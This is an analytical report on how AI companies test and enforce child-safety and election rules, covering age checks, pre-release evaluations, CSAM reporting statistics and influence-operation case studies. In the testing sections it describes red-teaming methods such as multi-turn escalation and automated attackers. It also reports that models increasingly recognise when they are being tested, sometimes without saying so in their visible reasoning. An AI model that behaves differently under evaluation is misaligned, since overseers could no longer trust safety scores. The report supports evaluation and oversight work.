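Creţu and colleagues found that a little further training on ordinary pictures of children undid most of their filter's effect. Even a perfect filter would not have prevented this. In their view, an open model is secure only if adapting it for abuse takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Adapting one currently takes less than an hour on cheaply rented hardware.

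Old releases remain a problem for years because companies cannot recall them, whatever they promise later. Portnoff and Simpson note that in November 2024, the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums had been released in 2022.

Open-weight developers therefore have to put most of their safeguards in place before release. The white paper advises them to build watermarking into the image generator itself, where it is harder to remove than a label added afterwards. Thorn found in 2025 that almost no open-source releases used provenance measures. It wants developers to clean training data, document misuse tests and take reports from users for open models as well as closed ones. Mistral told Thorn that it relied on user reports for its open models, and Thorn found that the company had not yet built in anything to deter abusive requests. Meta forbids child exploitation in the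 licence for its open models, which gives it a legal claim against someone who breaks the rule but no technical means of stopping them.

Researchers are working on models that stop functioning properly when someone retrains them for a harmful purpose. Kale and colleagues explain that these methods often require the developer to train on examples of what it wants to block, and training on CSAM is normally illegal. They propose that developers work with law enforcement or reporting hotlines such as NCMEC, which can lawfully hold the material.

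### When the child is the user

Anthropic mainly promises to keep children from using its chatbot, while OpenAI promises a different version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

Users of Claude.ai must confirm that they are 18 or over when they open an account. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists three ways for people whose accounts Anthropic has disabled to pass Yoti's age check: a selfie from which software estimates their age, a photograph of an identity document, or Yoti's app. Anthropic learns only whether the person passed. New laws in some US states require app stores to tell developers how old a user is. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude app uses this information to turn minors away.

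Because of the age limit, Anthropic does not have to design parental controls or a version of Claude.ai for teenagers. Children can still reach Claude through other organisations' products, and Anthropic's guidelines for those products leave much of the choice of safeguards to the organisations. Anthropic says they should add safeguards suited to their users, which "may include" age verification, content filters and monitoring.

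OpenAI admits users from the age of 13, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. The article also reports that bereaved parents and lawmakers were pressing the company to act, and that several lawsuits alleged ChatGPT had contributed to suicides. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and to be transparent. The company calls these its "intended model behavior", a goal that individual answers may not meet.

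To apply the principles, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that software would estimate whether an account belonged to a minor. Since August, ChatGPT has automatically moved users to a teenage version if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). By that description, an 11-year-old who has lied about their age could be given the teenage version instead of being turned away.

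Any system that estimates age will misjudge some people. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100 million adults, a million people would have to prove their age. Adults whom OpenAI misjudges can keep using a more restricted ChatGPT until they do so, but those whom Anthropic misjudges lose access to Claude. OpenAI can therefore flag users on weaker evidence, and in December it said it would treat users as minors whenever it was unsure.

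Google also makes products for users under 18. It told Thorn that it requires extra testing and safeguards before releasing them, and that they may also need features for parental supervision. This commitment covers Google's internal process and doesn't specify what a chatbot will refuse to discuss with a child.

Under OpenAI's more specific rules, ChatGPT should not engage in romantic or sexual role-play with a teenager. The August update added that ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The wider rule makes sense because a teenager can become attached to a chatbot without any role-play, but it is harder to test. A tester can spot a sexual scene at once but may need weeks of conversation to see dependence develop.

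On self-harm, the model should take extra care, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to talk to someone they trust. If the danger is immediate, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The principles also cover eating disorders, dangerous activities, drugs, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and change some other settings. They may also receive a warning in "limited high-risk situations". In August, OpenAI was extending these warnings to some situations involving eating disorders. These tools help only families who have linked their accounts. OpenAI also limits what it tells parents. Parents may not understand the danger if they learn too little, but a teenager who expects a full report may stop mentioning self-harm to the chatbot.

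## Companies' own tests before release

A developer that promises its model won't write false polling notices or role-play as a teenager's girlfriend can check this before release by asking the model to do those things many times and in many ways. Developers test each new model this way and publish results in its system card or a separate post. They do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, says the company ran every evaluation in-house except where the card names an outside tester.

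### How the tests work

In the simplest test, testers send the model a single request that breaks the usage policy, with no earlier conversation, and judge the reply. Anthropic runs one set of harmful requests and another of benign ones, to catch over-refusal. The most useful benign requests closely resemble harmful ones. For example, a benign request might ask for a text message reminding voters that the polls close at eight, and the harmful version might ask for the same message with the wrong closing time, six.

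Someone who asks how groomers win a child's trust may be a worried parent or an offender, and the wording may not show which. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 separately on requests with this kind of ambiguity.

People who want something forbidden often don't ask for it outright, so testers also simulate whole conversations. The simulated user, usually another model, starts with something harmless and works towards the real request over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The model has to infer that intent from the whole conversation and try to calm the situation.

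A large test produces thousands of replies, so companies often have another model grade them. The grading model receives the company's policy, the conversation and instructions on how to judge it, and returns a verdict. Staff can check a sample by hand. Model grading is fast and fairly consistent, but it makes mistakes. If a grading model misjudged 1 percent of 600 replies, six verdicts would be wrong, enough to hide the difference between scores of 100 percent and 99.8 percent.

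Red teamers try whatever prompts they think might work, without needing a fixed list, and change their approach when the model refuses. Anthropic recruits crowd workers for some of its adversarial testing. OpenAI uses people inside and outside the company, as well as an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Red teamers can find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a standard test. But because they search deliberately, their results don't show how common those weaknesses are.

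Outside experts can also test versions of a model that the public never sees. Anthropic (2026) says in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that some outside evaluators receive versions without harmlessness training, so they can see what the model could do if someone got past its refusals. The company arranges this work under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation but not child sexual abuse.

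Testers also have to decide how much of the product to include, which affects what the scores measure. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without the product's safeguards, to see whether the model itself behaves well. It runs its tests for users under 18 with its protections for teenagers switched on, which is closer to what a teenager would encounter.

The difficulty of the prompts matters at least as much. Anthropic made new tests for Opus 4.6 because the older ones were "nearing saturation", meaning that models scored so close to 100 percent that their results barely differed. OpenAI had the same problem and now uses "Production Benchmarks", which draw on real conversations that its existing models had not handled ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average use. A model that scores 85 percent on such a test may well be safer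 than a rival that scores 100 percent on an easier one, so ranking companies by their published scores makes little sense.

### Anthropic's election tests of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a little over six months before the US midterms, Anthropic published the results of its election tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | What the testers used | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
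| Election rules in the usage policy | 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests | 100% appropriate responses | 99.8% appropriate responses |
| Influence operations | Simulated conversations of several turns | 94% appropriate responses | 90% appropriate responses |
| Political even-handedness | Prompts expressing views from across the political spectrum | 95% | 96% |
| Use of web search | More than 600 questions about the midterms | Searched 92% of the time | Searched 95% of the time |

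The prompts in the first test imitate the way people talk to Claude about elections. Some of the harmful prompts ask for election misinformation, and some of the legitimate ones ask for campaign content or civic engagement material. If the testers ran each of the 600 prompts once, Sonnet 4.6's score of 99.8 percent means it gave one wrong response.

Anthropic doesn't say whether Sonnet 4.6's one error was helping with a harmful request or refusing a legitimate one. This hardly matters for a single error, but a combined score could hide which kind of error a worse model makes. A model that wrote six pieces of election misinformation would score 99 percent, the same as one that wrongly refused six legitimate requests. Publishing separate scores for harmful and legitimate requests would solve this problem.

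The models did noticeably worse on the influence operations test than on the first test. In this test, the simulated user follows the step-by-step tactics of someone running a covert campaign. One likely reason for the worse results is that the separate steps can look like ordinary work, so the model has to recognise what they are for. For example, a novelist might invent a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and a marketer might write one message in ten different voices.

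Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations this test used, so readers can't tell how precise the scores are. If there were 50, a score of 94 percent would mean 47 appropriate responses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 99 percent, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 would differ by only two conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the interval would be about 92 to 95 percent, and the difference between the models would be real. Anthropic also doesn't say how bad the failures were, although a model that wrote one fake biography before refusing the rest would do much less damage than one that planned the whole campaign.

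The even-handedness test is the easiest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic has published its method and dataset. The test measures how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially Claude responds to people with different political views. Someone still has to decide what counts as impartial, since two answers can be equally long and polite while one makes the better case. But anyone who disagrees with Anthropic's definition of impartiality can rerun the test with their own.

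The web search test included different wordings of the same question, such as who was running in the midterms, which candidates had officially filed, and what the current field looked like. Opus 4.7 failed to search about one time in twelve. Questions about current candidates plainly need a search, even though some other questions about voting don't. Anthropic concluded that Claude "consistently" directs people to up-to-date information, which seems slightly overstated for Opus 4.7. The result also applies only when web search is switched on.

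Before launching Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could run an influence operation by itself, planning and carrying out a multi-step campaign with no human prompting. With their normal training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then ran the test without those safeguards to measure what the models could do. It published no exact scores but reported that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. The company judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

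This last result is probably the most important. Weaker models were bad at running campaigns, which gave some protection. That protection is disappearing, so more now depends on whether the model refuses and whether someone notices when it doesn't. The result also means that an equally capable model without safeguards, such as one that users have downloaded and retrained, could do much of this work for anyone.

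All of these scores are for two models in April. By the time Americans voted in November, Anthropic had released newer ones, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic kept testing. The February card for Opus 4.6 had a section on political bias but none on election integrity or influence campaigns, while the later card for Claude Sonnet 5 had sections on both of those topics. The contents of the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 also covers malicious influence campaigns, but that model came out on 9 November, six days after the vote.

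### How much a high score proves

Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on 300 harmful election requests. The rule of thumb that puts the upper limit of its true failure rate at about 1 percent comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on a harmful request. The probability that it gets through 300 requests without failing is

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

If *p* were 1 percent, this would be about 0.05, so a model that fails once in every hundred harmful requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. A lower failure rate would make a perfect score more likely, so statisticians give 1 percent as the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmful requests without a failure.

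If Sonnet 4.6's single mistake was on a harmful request, the upper limit on its true failure rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the 300 requests are a random sample of the harmful requests people will make, and that the grader judged all of them correctly. The first assumption is weaker, because company staff wrote or selected the prompts and can't include a trick that nobody has invented yet.

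As with image filters, repeated attempts improve a user's odds. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 94 percent of attempts to use it for an influence operation. At that rate, the chance of ten appropriate responses in a row would be 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or about 54 percent, so someone who made ten attempts would have about a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At Sonnet 4.6's rate of 90 percent, that chance would be about 65 percent.

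This second calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model always fails on six scenarios out of a hundred and never fails on the other 94. A person who picked one scenario at random and repeated it ten times would then have a 6 percent chance of success, the same as after one attempt. Somebody who tried a different scenario each time would still have roughly a 46 percent chance. Real users fall somewhere between these two cases, though they may do better than either figure suggests because they learn from each refusal. The company may also notice and ban them after a few attempts.

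OpenAI directly tests the effect of repeated attempts to get unsafe help from GPT-6 Astra. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adjusts its strategy based on the answers. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is much harder to meet than an average over single attempts, and more realistic.

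OpenAI also used attackers that had played no part in training the model, so that the test wasn't limited to attacks the model had already seen. A related test used fixed prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from such an attacker. The same approach would suit tests for influence operations and grooming, where users are just as likely to keep trying.

All these tests also rely on the model behaving the same way with testers as with real users. This has become less certain because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always express it in its visible reasoning. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that, without a change of course, future versions will always be aware that they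 are being tested.

It isn't clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects results on elections and child protection. It inflates a score only if the model is less likely to suspect a test when it is dealing with real users. A blunt request for fake polling notices looks much the same from a tester or a real user, so a model that refuses because it suspects a test would probably refuse the real request too. The risk seems greater in long simulated conversations, the tests that come closest to real abuse, because many small details may reveal that the user is artificial.

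Ordinary errors can affect published scores too. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and corrected some of its health scores on 22 September, because it had set up the original runs wrongly. Anthropic corrected several graphs in its Fable 5 card that were labeled with the wrong model's name. Neither correction involved elections or child safety, and both companies disclosed their changes. But an outsider would have had little chance of spotting the error in the health test, because the scores looked plausible.

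### What the cards report about children

Companies that signed the Safety by Design principles, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to try to publish child-safety information with each model. Recent model cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include sections on child safety. xAI never signed the principles, so it is not bound by this promise.

Anthropic's 2026 assessments of its models don't show steady improvement. In the summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges "room for improvement in some areas of child safety" and that some results in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on child safety and in several other areas.

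Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's safeguard results as mixed. The model rarely refused benign requests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful prompts somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. These results cover many kinds of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model got worse on child safety in particular.

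Child-safety results for Claude Fable 5.2 should generally hold for Claude Mythos 5.2, and vice versa. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which is why Anthropic can offer it to everyone, but those safeguards are unrelated to child safety.

Anthropic handled most of the problems in Fable 5 by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, and said it was working on them in training for future models. Changing the system prompt is a sensible emergency fix because the company can write a new one in a day without retraining the model. In the Fable 5.1 tests, the safety instructions in the system prompt again improved the model's responses.

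But the fix applies to Claude.ai, which is for adults only. Other organisations write their own system prompts for the products they build with Claude, so products made for children would not automatically get the new instructions. An adult who wants to misuse the model could also choose a product without them. Other safeguards may still catch the problem, but these gaps are a good reason to prefer a fix in training.

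OpenAI included its rules for teenagers in GPT-6 Astra's post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training when the developer shapes how it responds to people.

OpenAI tests how well the model follows those rules in six categories:

- sexual content
- emotional reliance on the chatbot
- eating disorders
- age-restricted goods and services, and dangerous challenges or activities
- gore
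- self-harm

The prompts include some of the hardest examples from real use and deliberate attempts to get round the rules. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI cautions that because it chose hard cases, the scores do not show how often ChatGPT responds badly to teenagers in ordinary use.

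These tests measure whether the model follows its protections for teenagers once the age check has correctly identified a user as a teenager. A 14-year-old whom the software takes for an adult gets the adult rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognised nine teenagers in ten and the model then responded properly 95 percent of the time. About 86 percent of teenagers' difficult requests would get the response that OpenAI intends for teenagers. Readers would need both figures to know how well the promise works in practice.

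A score for emotional reliance is also limited because it measures how the model replies and does not show whether a teenager would come to depend on the model.

OpenAI has continued to include these tests as it releases new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card OpenAI released on 7 October, has a section on users under 18. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, had got worse in some respects. It adjusted what the models refuse in high-risk areas, which according to Mowshowitz solved part of the problem. This finding isn't specific to children, but together with Anthropic's results it is a reason not to assume that each new model is safer than the last.

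Comparing results over a longer period is difficult. Anthropic has even moved child safety within its cards. In the Opus 4.6 card it was in a section on user wellbeing, alongside suicide and eating disorders, and in the Sonnet 5 card it had its own section. Moving a topic doesn't by itself make results less comparable, but when a company changes which prompts belong to a category, or how it grades the replies, a higher score may only reflect an easier test.

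OpenAI deals with this by running an older model through the new test and publishing the two results side by side. It warns readers not to compare scores across cards. The paired results allow a fair comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with a model from two years earlier. A small set of secret, unchanging prompts would help, even if the newest models eventually got all of them right, because a sudden drop in scores would be easy to see.

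### The tests that the law prevents

All of these methods assume that testers may lawfully produce the material they are testing for. They generally may if it is text, because US law on CSAM concerns visual material, so a tester who has a written failure does not possess CSAM. Claude Fable 5 produces only text, so Anthropic's staff can ask it for a grooming message, read the reply and keep any failures for the next round of tests.

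Testing whether an image generator will produce CSAM may be a crime if the model does produce it. US federal law prohibits making and possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and has no general exception for safety testing. A person accused of possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. That may help someone who comes across such a file by accident, but a company could not rely on it to run a test with 300 prompts.

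The law obstructs each stage of an ordinary test. Someone who prompts a model to try to get an abusive image may be attempting an offence, even if the model refuses. If the model complies, the tester has made the image and the company possesses it. Staff can't keep it to compare with the next model's output, send it to a contractor for grading, or use it to train the model to refuse. The legal risk is greatest for testers of badly protected models, which most need testing.

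Companies can work around some of this. They can test separately for adult sexual content and realistic children, as Thorn's white paper suggests. They can also send abusive prompts to the filter while the image generator is disconnected. This second test measures how many prompts the filter would stop without creating any images, but it doesn't show what the generator would have done with the others. Companies therefore have only indirect evidence on the most important question about an image model, which is whether it can produce CSAM when the filters fail.

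Britain has a similar law, which makes it an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such material. One likely tester is the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. The government also promised to bring experts together to work out how to run the tests securely and look after the testers.

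The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the proposal to permit testing but wanted the government to make it compulsory for developers. A British authorisation would not protect anyone from prosecution in the United States, where most of the large signatories of Safety by Design are based, so an American company that wanted a direct test of its image generator would probably have to let an authorised body carry it out in Britain.

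## What companies report about enforcing their rules

After releasing a model, a developer can look for abuse in how people use it. On child protection, large developers mostly publish counts of reports to NCMEC. On elections, they publish case studies of influence operations but hardly any totals.

### From an upload to a police referral

When someone uploads a picture to a chatbot, the company's software first compares the picture's hash, or digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known CSAM. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. Perceptual hashes stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, so the company has to choose how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

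A wrong entry on the list would flag the same innocent picture at every company that uses it. NCMEC's analysts therefore review a file at least three times before adding its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them.

New material is not on the hash list. Classifiers can detect it, but their results are more likely to be wrong than a close hash match because no analyst has seen the pictures.

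US law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement or child sex trafficking on their services to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but it does not require them to search for it. Pledges such as Safety by Design matter because the companies that sign them promise to search.

NCMEC makes the reports available to law enforcement and sorts them by usefulness. A "referral" has enough information for the police to act on, usually including details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report has too little, or concerns a viral picture that many people have already reported. For more than 10 percent of the industry's reports in 2025, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened. It named 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character.AI and Invoke. Invoke had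 signed the Safety by Design principles, so a company can meet its promise to report abuse and still send many reports that don't show where the offence happened. NCMEC added that Amazon's and xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

Anthropic says it may respond to abuse by warning the user, changing the user's prompt or restricting the account, and that it may ban the account if the abuse is severe or repeated. It also trains Claude to respond with a prevention message when someone seems to be asking for child sexual abuse material.

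### The latest counts

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and the classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. The company does not explain the remaining 254.

OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports in the same six months. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597, covering 126,226 pieces of content. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and it also edits pictures, which gives an offender a reason to upload one. The difference in reports therefore does not measure how much more abusive OpenAI's users are or how much more vigilant the company is.

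The number of reports can also differ from the number of offenders or pictures. OpenAI explains in its notes on the 2025 figures that it may send several reports about the same user or file, and that the total includes supplemental reports. Anthropic's breakdown by detection method is more informative than OpenAI's single total, because readers could at least see that a jump after the company installs a better classifier came from classifier reports.

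### How one company's scans distorted the national figures

NCMEC also counts the reports it receives that involve generative AI in some way. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, there were 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. That looks like an explosion in AI-generated abuse, but the breakdown for 2025 is quite different:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
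|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' reports, from scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users who engaged with or altered a CSAM file using AI, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to make AI-generated CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
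| Users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Only about one report in 200 definitely concerned a user who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, although some of the 133,000 vague reports may have too.

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with a connection to AI. Amazon submitted 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-generated material. The New York Times nevertheless described a flood of AI-made abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The confusion arose because companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's reporting form for several different reasons. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies about the form, suspected that the number was being misinterpreted. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report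 Statistics* sets out what reporters eventually learned, which was that Amazon had scanned the data it used to train AI models and reported matches with known CSAM.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned CSAM. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" for matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of this only a week before Bloomberg's article appeared, even though Amazon sits on NCMEC's board. NCMEC could not check the reports because they contained neither the files nor their hashes.

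Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026) that Amazon was "really an outlier" and questioned where the data had come from. Amazon replied, there and in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that scans of training data cannot provide the same detail as tools that monitor customers. That is partly fair, since a picture from the public web has no user account attached. But Amazon could surely have told NCMEC where it downloaded the picture.

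Amazon was acting on its Safety by Design promise to clean its training data. That promise was to report "any confirmed CSAM", but nobody had confirmed Amazon's matches. Amazon's number looks by far the worst, but the company may well have searched harder than most. Companies that have not started scanning have no matches to report. Anthropic, for example, told Thorn that in the year to March 2025 it was still setting up hash matching for its training data.

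The figures also have an error in the opposite direction, because companies leave many AI-generated files unmarked. Since October 2023, they have been able to mark individual files in their reports as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000. This is probably partly because good fakes are hard to recognise, but investigators need to know which files are generated. Police who mistake a generated picture for a photograph may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist, and they may leave a real child in danger if they dismiss a photograph as generated.

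NCMEC says that 182,000 reports in 2025 involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. That number matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four-fifths of it comes from the reports without text prompts. Without a prompt, it is hard to tell whether a user wanted the AI to produce a new image, describe the existing one or do something else. The reports still matter because all of these users are suspected of having handled CSAM, but they are weak evidence of how much new material people make with AI.

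Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more precise options. NCMEC replied that it had begun modernising the system, which will take several years, and that companies decide how much to disclose on any form. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for common standards to make reports more useful to investigators and a consistent way to classify suspected synthetic content.

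### How investigators find influence operations

Election enforcement has no equivalent of the hash list. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests such as translating text, changing code or building a website in a "gray zone" because they can be innocent or part of a covert campaign. A classifier can help investigators decide where to look, but they usually need to connect several accounts to one another and to posts elsewhere on the internet before they can call the activity a covert campaign.

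AI companies often depend on other companies to enforce their rules. No single company could see the whole campaign described in OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). Investigators traced comments written with ChatGPT to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram, and articles written with it to five websites. Microsoft had already exposed some of the websites. After OpenAI shared what it had found, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection.

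The first lead sometimes also comes from outside the company. OpenAI (2024) began investigating a Russian operation it named Stop News after reading about signs of it in a Meta threat report. OpenAI banned the accounts, and a year later it banned the group again. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) adds that the operators had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. A ban makes a campaign harder to run, but the people behind it can open new accounts or switch to another company's tools.

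Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish threat reports too, and OpenAI published several in 2026. Its February update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes four covert influence operations, as well as romance scams and other fraud. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that created fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to support an influencer who criticised the United States. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

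### The fake journalists and the fake think tank

OpenAI reported its most serious cases on 8 October, less than four weeks before the midterms. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian operation, which the company named Bogus Bylines, and a Russian one named Dark Clark.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran war to real publications under their names. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these bylines at roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized ones that cover international affairs. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying the copy "looked and felt and read authentic". Many of the articles drew few comments or shares. OpenAI thought the operation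 resembled the work of a firm for hire, but did not name a client or a specific group.

The Russian group worked in Latin America through the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank with a fictitious head named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim publicly.

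OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by their impact, and few get more than a 2. It gave the Iranian operation a 4 and the Russian one a 5, the first it had rated as high-impact, according to Johnson. Unlike most earlier campaigns, they reached people through stories placed in established media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that OpenAI found such stories seemed to travel further than posts from fake social media accounts.

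NPR also reported that the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. These gave OpenAI's investigators a rare view inside the operation, including its wage scales and its hiring and firing decisions. But some claims of success therefore come from operatives who had reason to impress their bosses. OpenAI also assessed the impact itself, and outsiders can look up the published articles, fact-checks and official denials as evidence. If the group used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, losing its accounts may have done little to stop the forgeries.

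A detailed case like this is much better evidence than a total number of bans because journalists and researchers can check parts of it. It shows that OpenAI enforces its rules against influence operations at least some of the time, and that the Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles before the company announced that it had stopped the group. Neither operation, as described, involved false information about how or when to vote, so the case has little bearing on that part of the companies' election promises.

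### OpenAI's election operations center

OpenAI opened its Election Operations Center for the midterms in the last week of October. Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said it brought teams together to respond quickly to new problems and enforce OpenAI's policies during voting. According to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), the center was to stay open until officials had counted all the votes. Its staff would look for misinformation and other attempts to disrupt the election. ChatGPT would rely on the Associated Press for results. Parks adds that the center was also meant to keep OpenAI's models from acting in a "rogue way", which is a different problem from customers breaking the rules.

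Anthropic set up a similar team. In *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, an article for the Chinese news outlet The Paper, 陈 (2026) describes the two election war rooms as each company's first.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from the center in the month since the vote. If the center found nothing, that could mean that few people tried to misuse ChatGPT, that the model refused their requests, or that the staff missed them. Even a short report would help if it included how many accounts the center acted on, what the users were trying to do, and how long each response took.

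Companies generally publish less about enforcing their election rules than their child protection rules. OpenAI's transparency page gives half-yearly totals for reports to NCMEC and government requests for data, but neither its page nor Anthropic's gives a total for election violations. The law probably explains much of the difference. US law has no reporting requirement for fake polling notices comparable to the one for suspected CSAM, which companies must report each time they become aware of it and can therefore easily count.

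### The missing denominator

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Abuse may have increased, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or Claude may have gained many users. The total combines violations of Anthropic's usage policy, terms of service and rules on supported regions without separating them, so it could include millions of people whose only violation was signing up from an unsupported country.

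The problem applies to every count of this kind. Roughly speaking,

reports = users × abusive acts per user × share detected × reports per detected act

Companies publish the number on the left and usually none of the four on the right. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose by about 70 percent, from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 a year later. As a hypothetical example, if the number of users grew by half and the share of abuse that OpenAI detected rose from 60 to 68 percent, reports would rise by 70 percent with no change in the average user's behavior. A WIRED article from December 2025, *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, says that a company may also report more because it has changed its automated moderation or its criteria for sending a report.

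A low number of reports is just as hard to interpret. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only a little over 300 sent any reports in 2025. Presumably some of the others had nothing to report and some weren't looking for material to report.

Some of the missing numbers would be easy to publish. A company could give a rate per million uploads scanned instead of a total. It could also break down its bans by the rule broken and say what share of its CSAM reports a person had confirmed. Amazon would have prevented months of confusion by publishing that last figure.

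Anthropic reports that it received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of the bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. The reversals were under 0.4 percent of all bans, but the share of mistaken bans could be higher because some people who were wrongly banned may not have appealed. If Anthropic gave separate figures for each rule, readers could see whether, for example, it was wrongly banning campaign volunteers.

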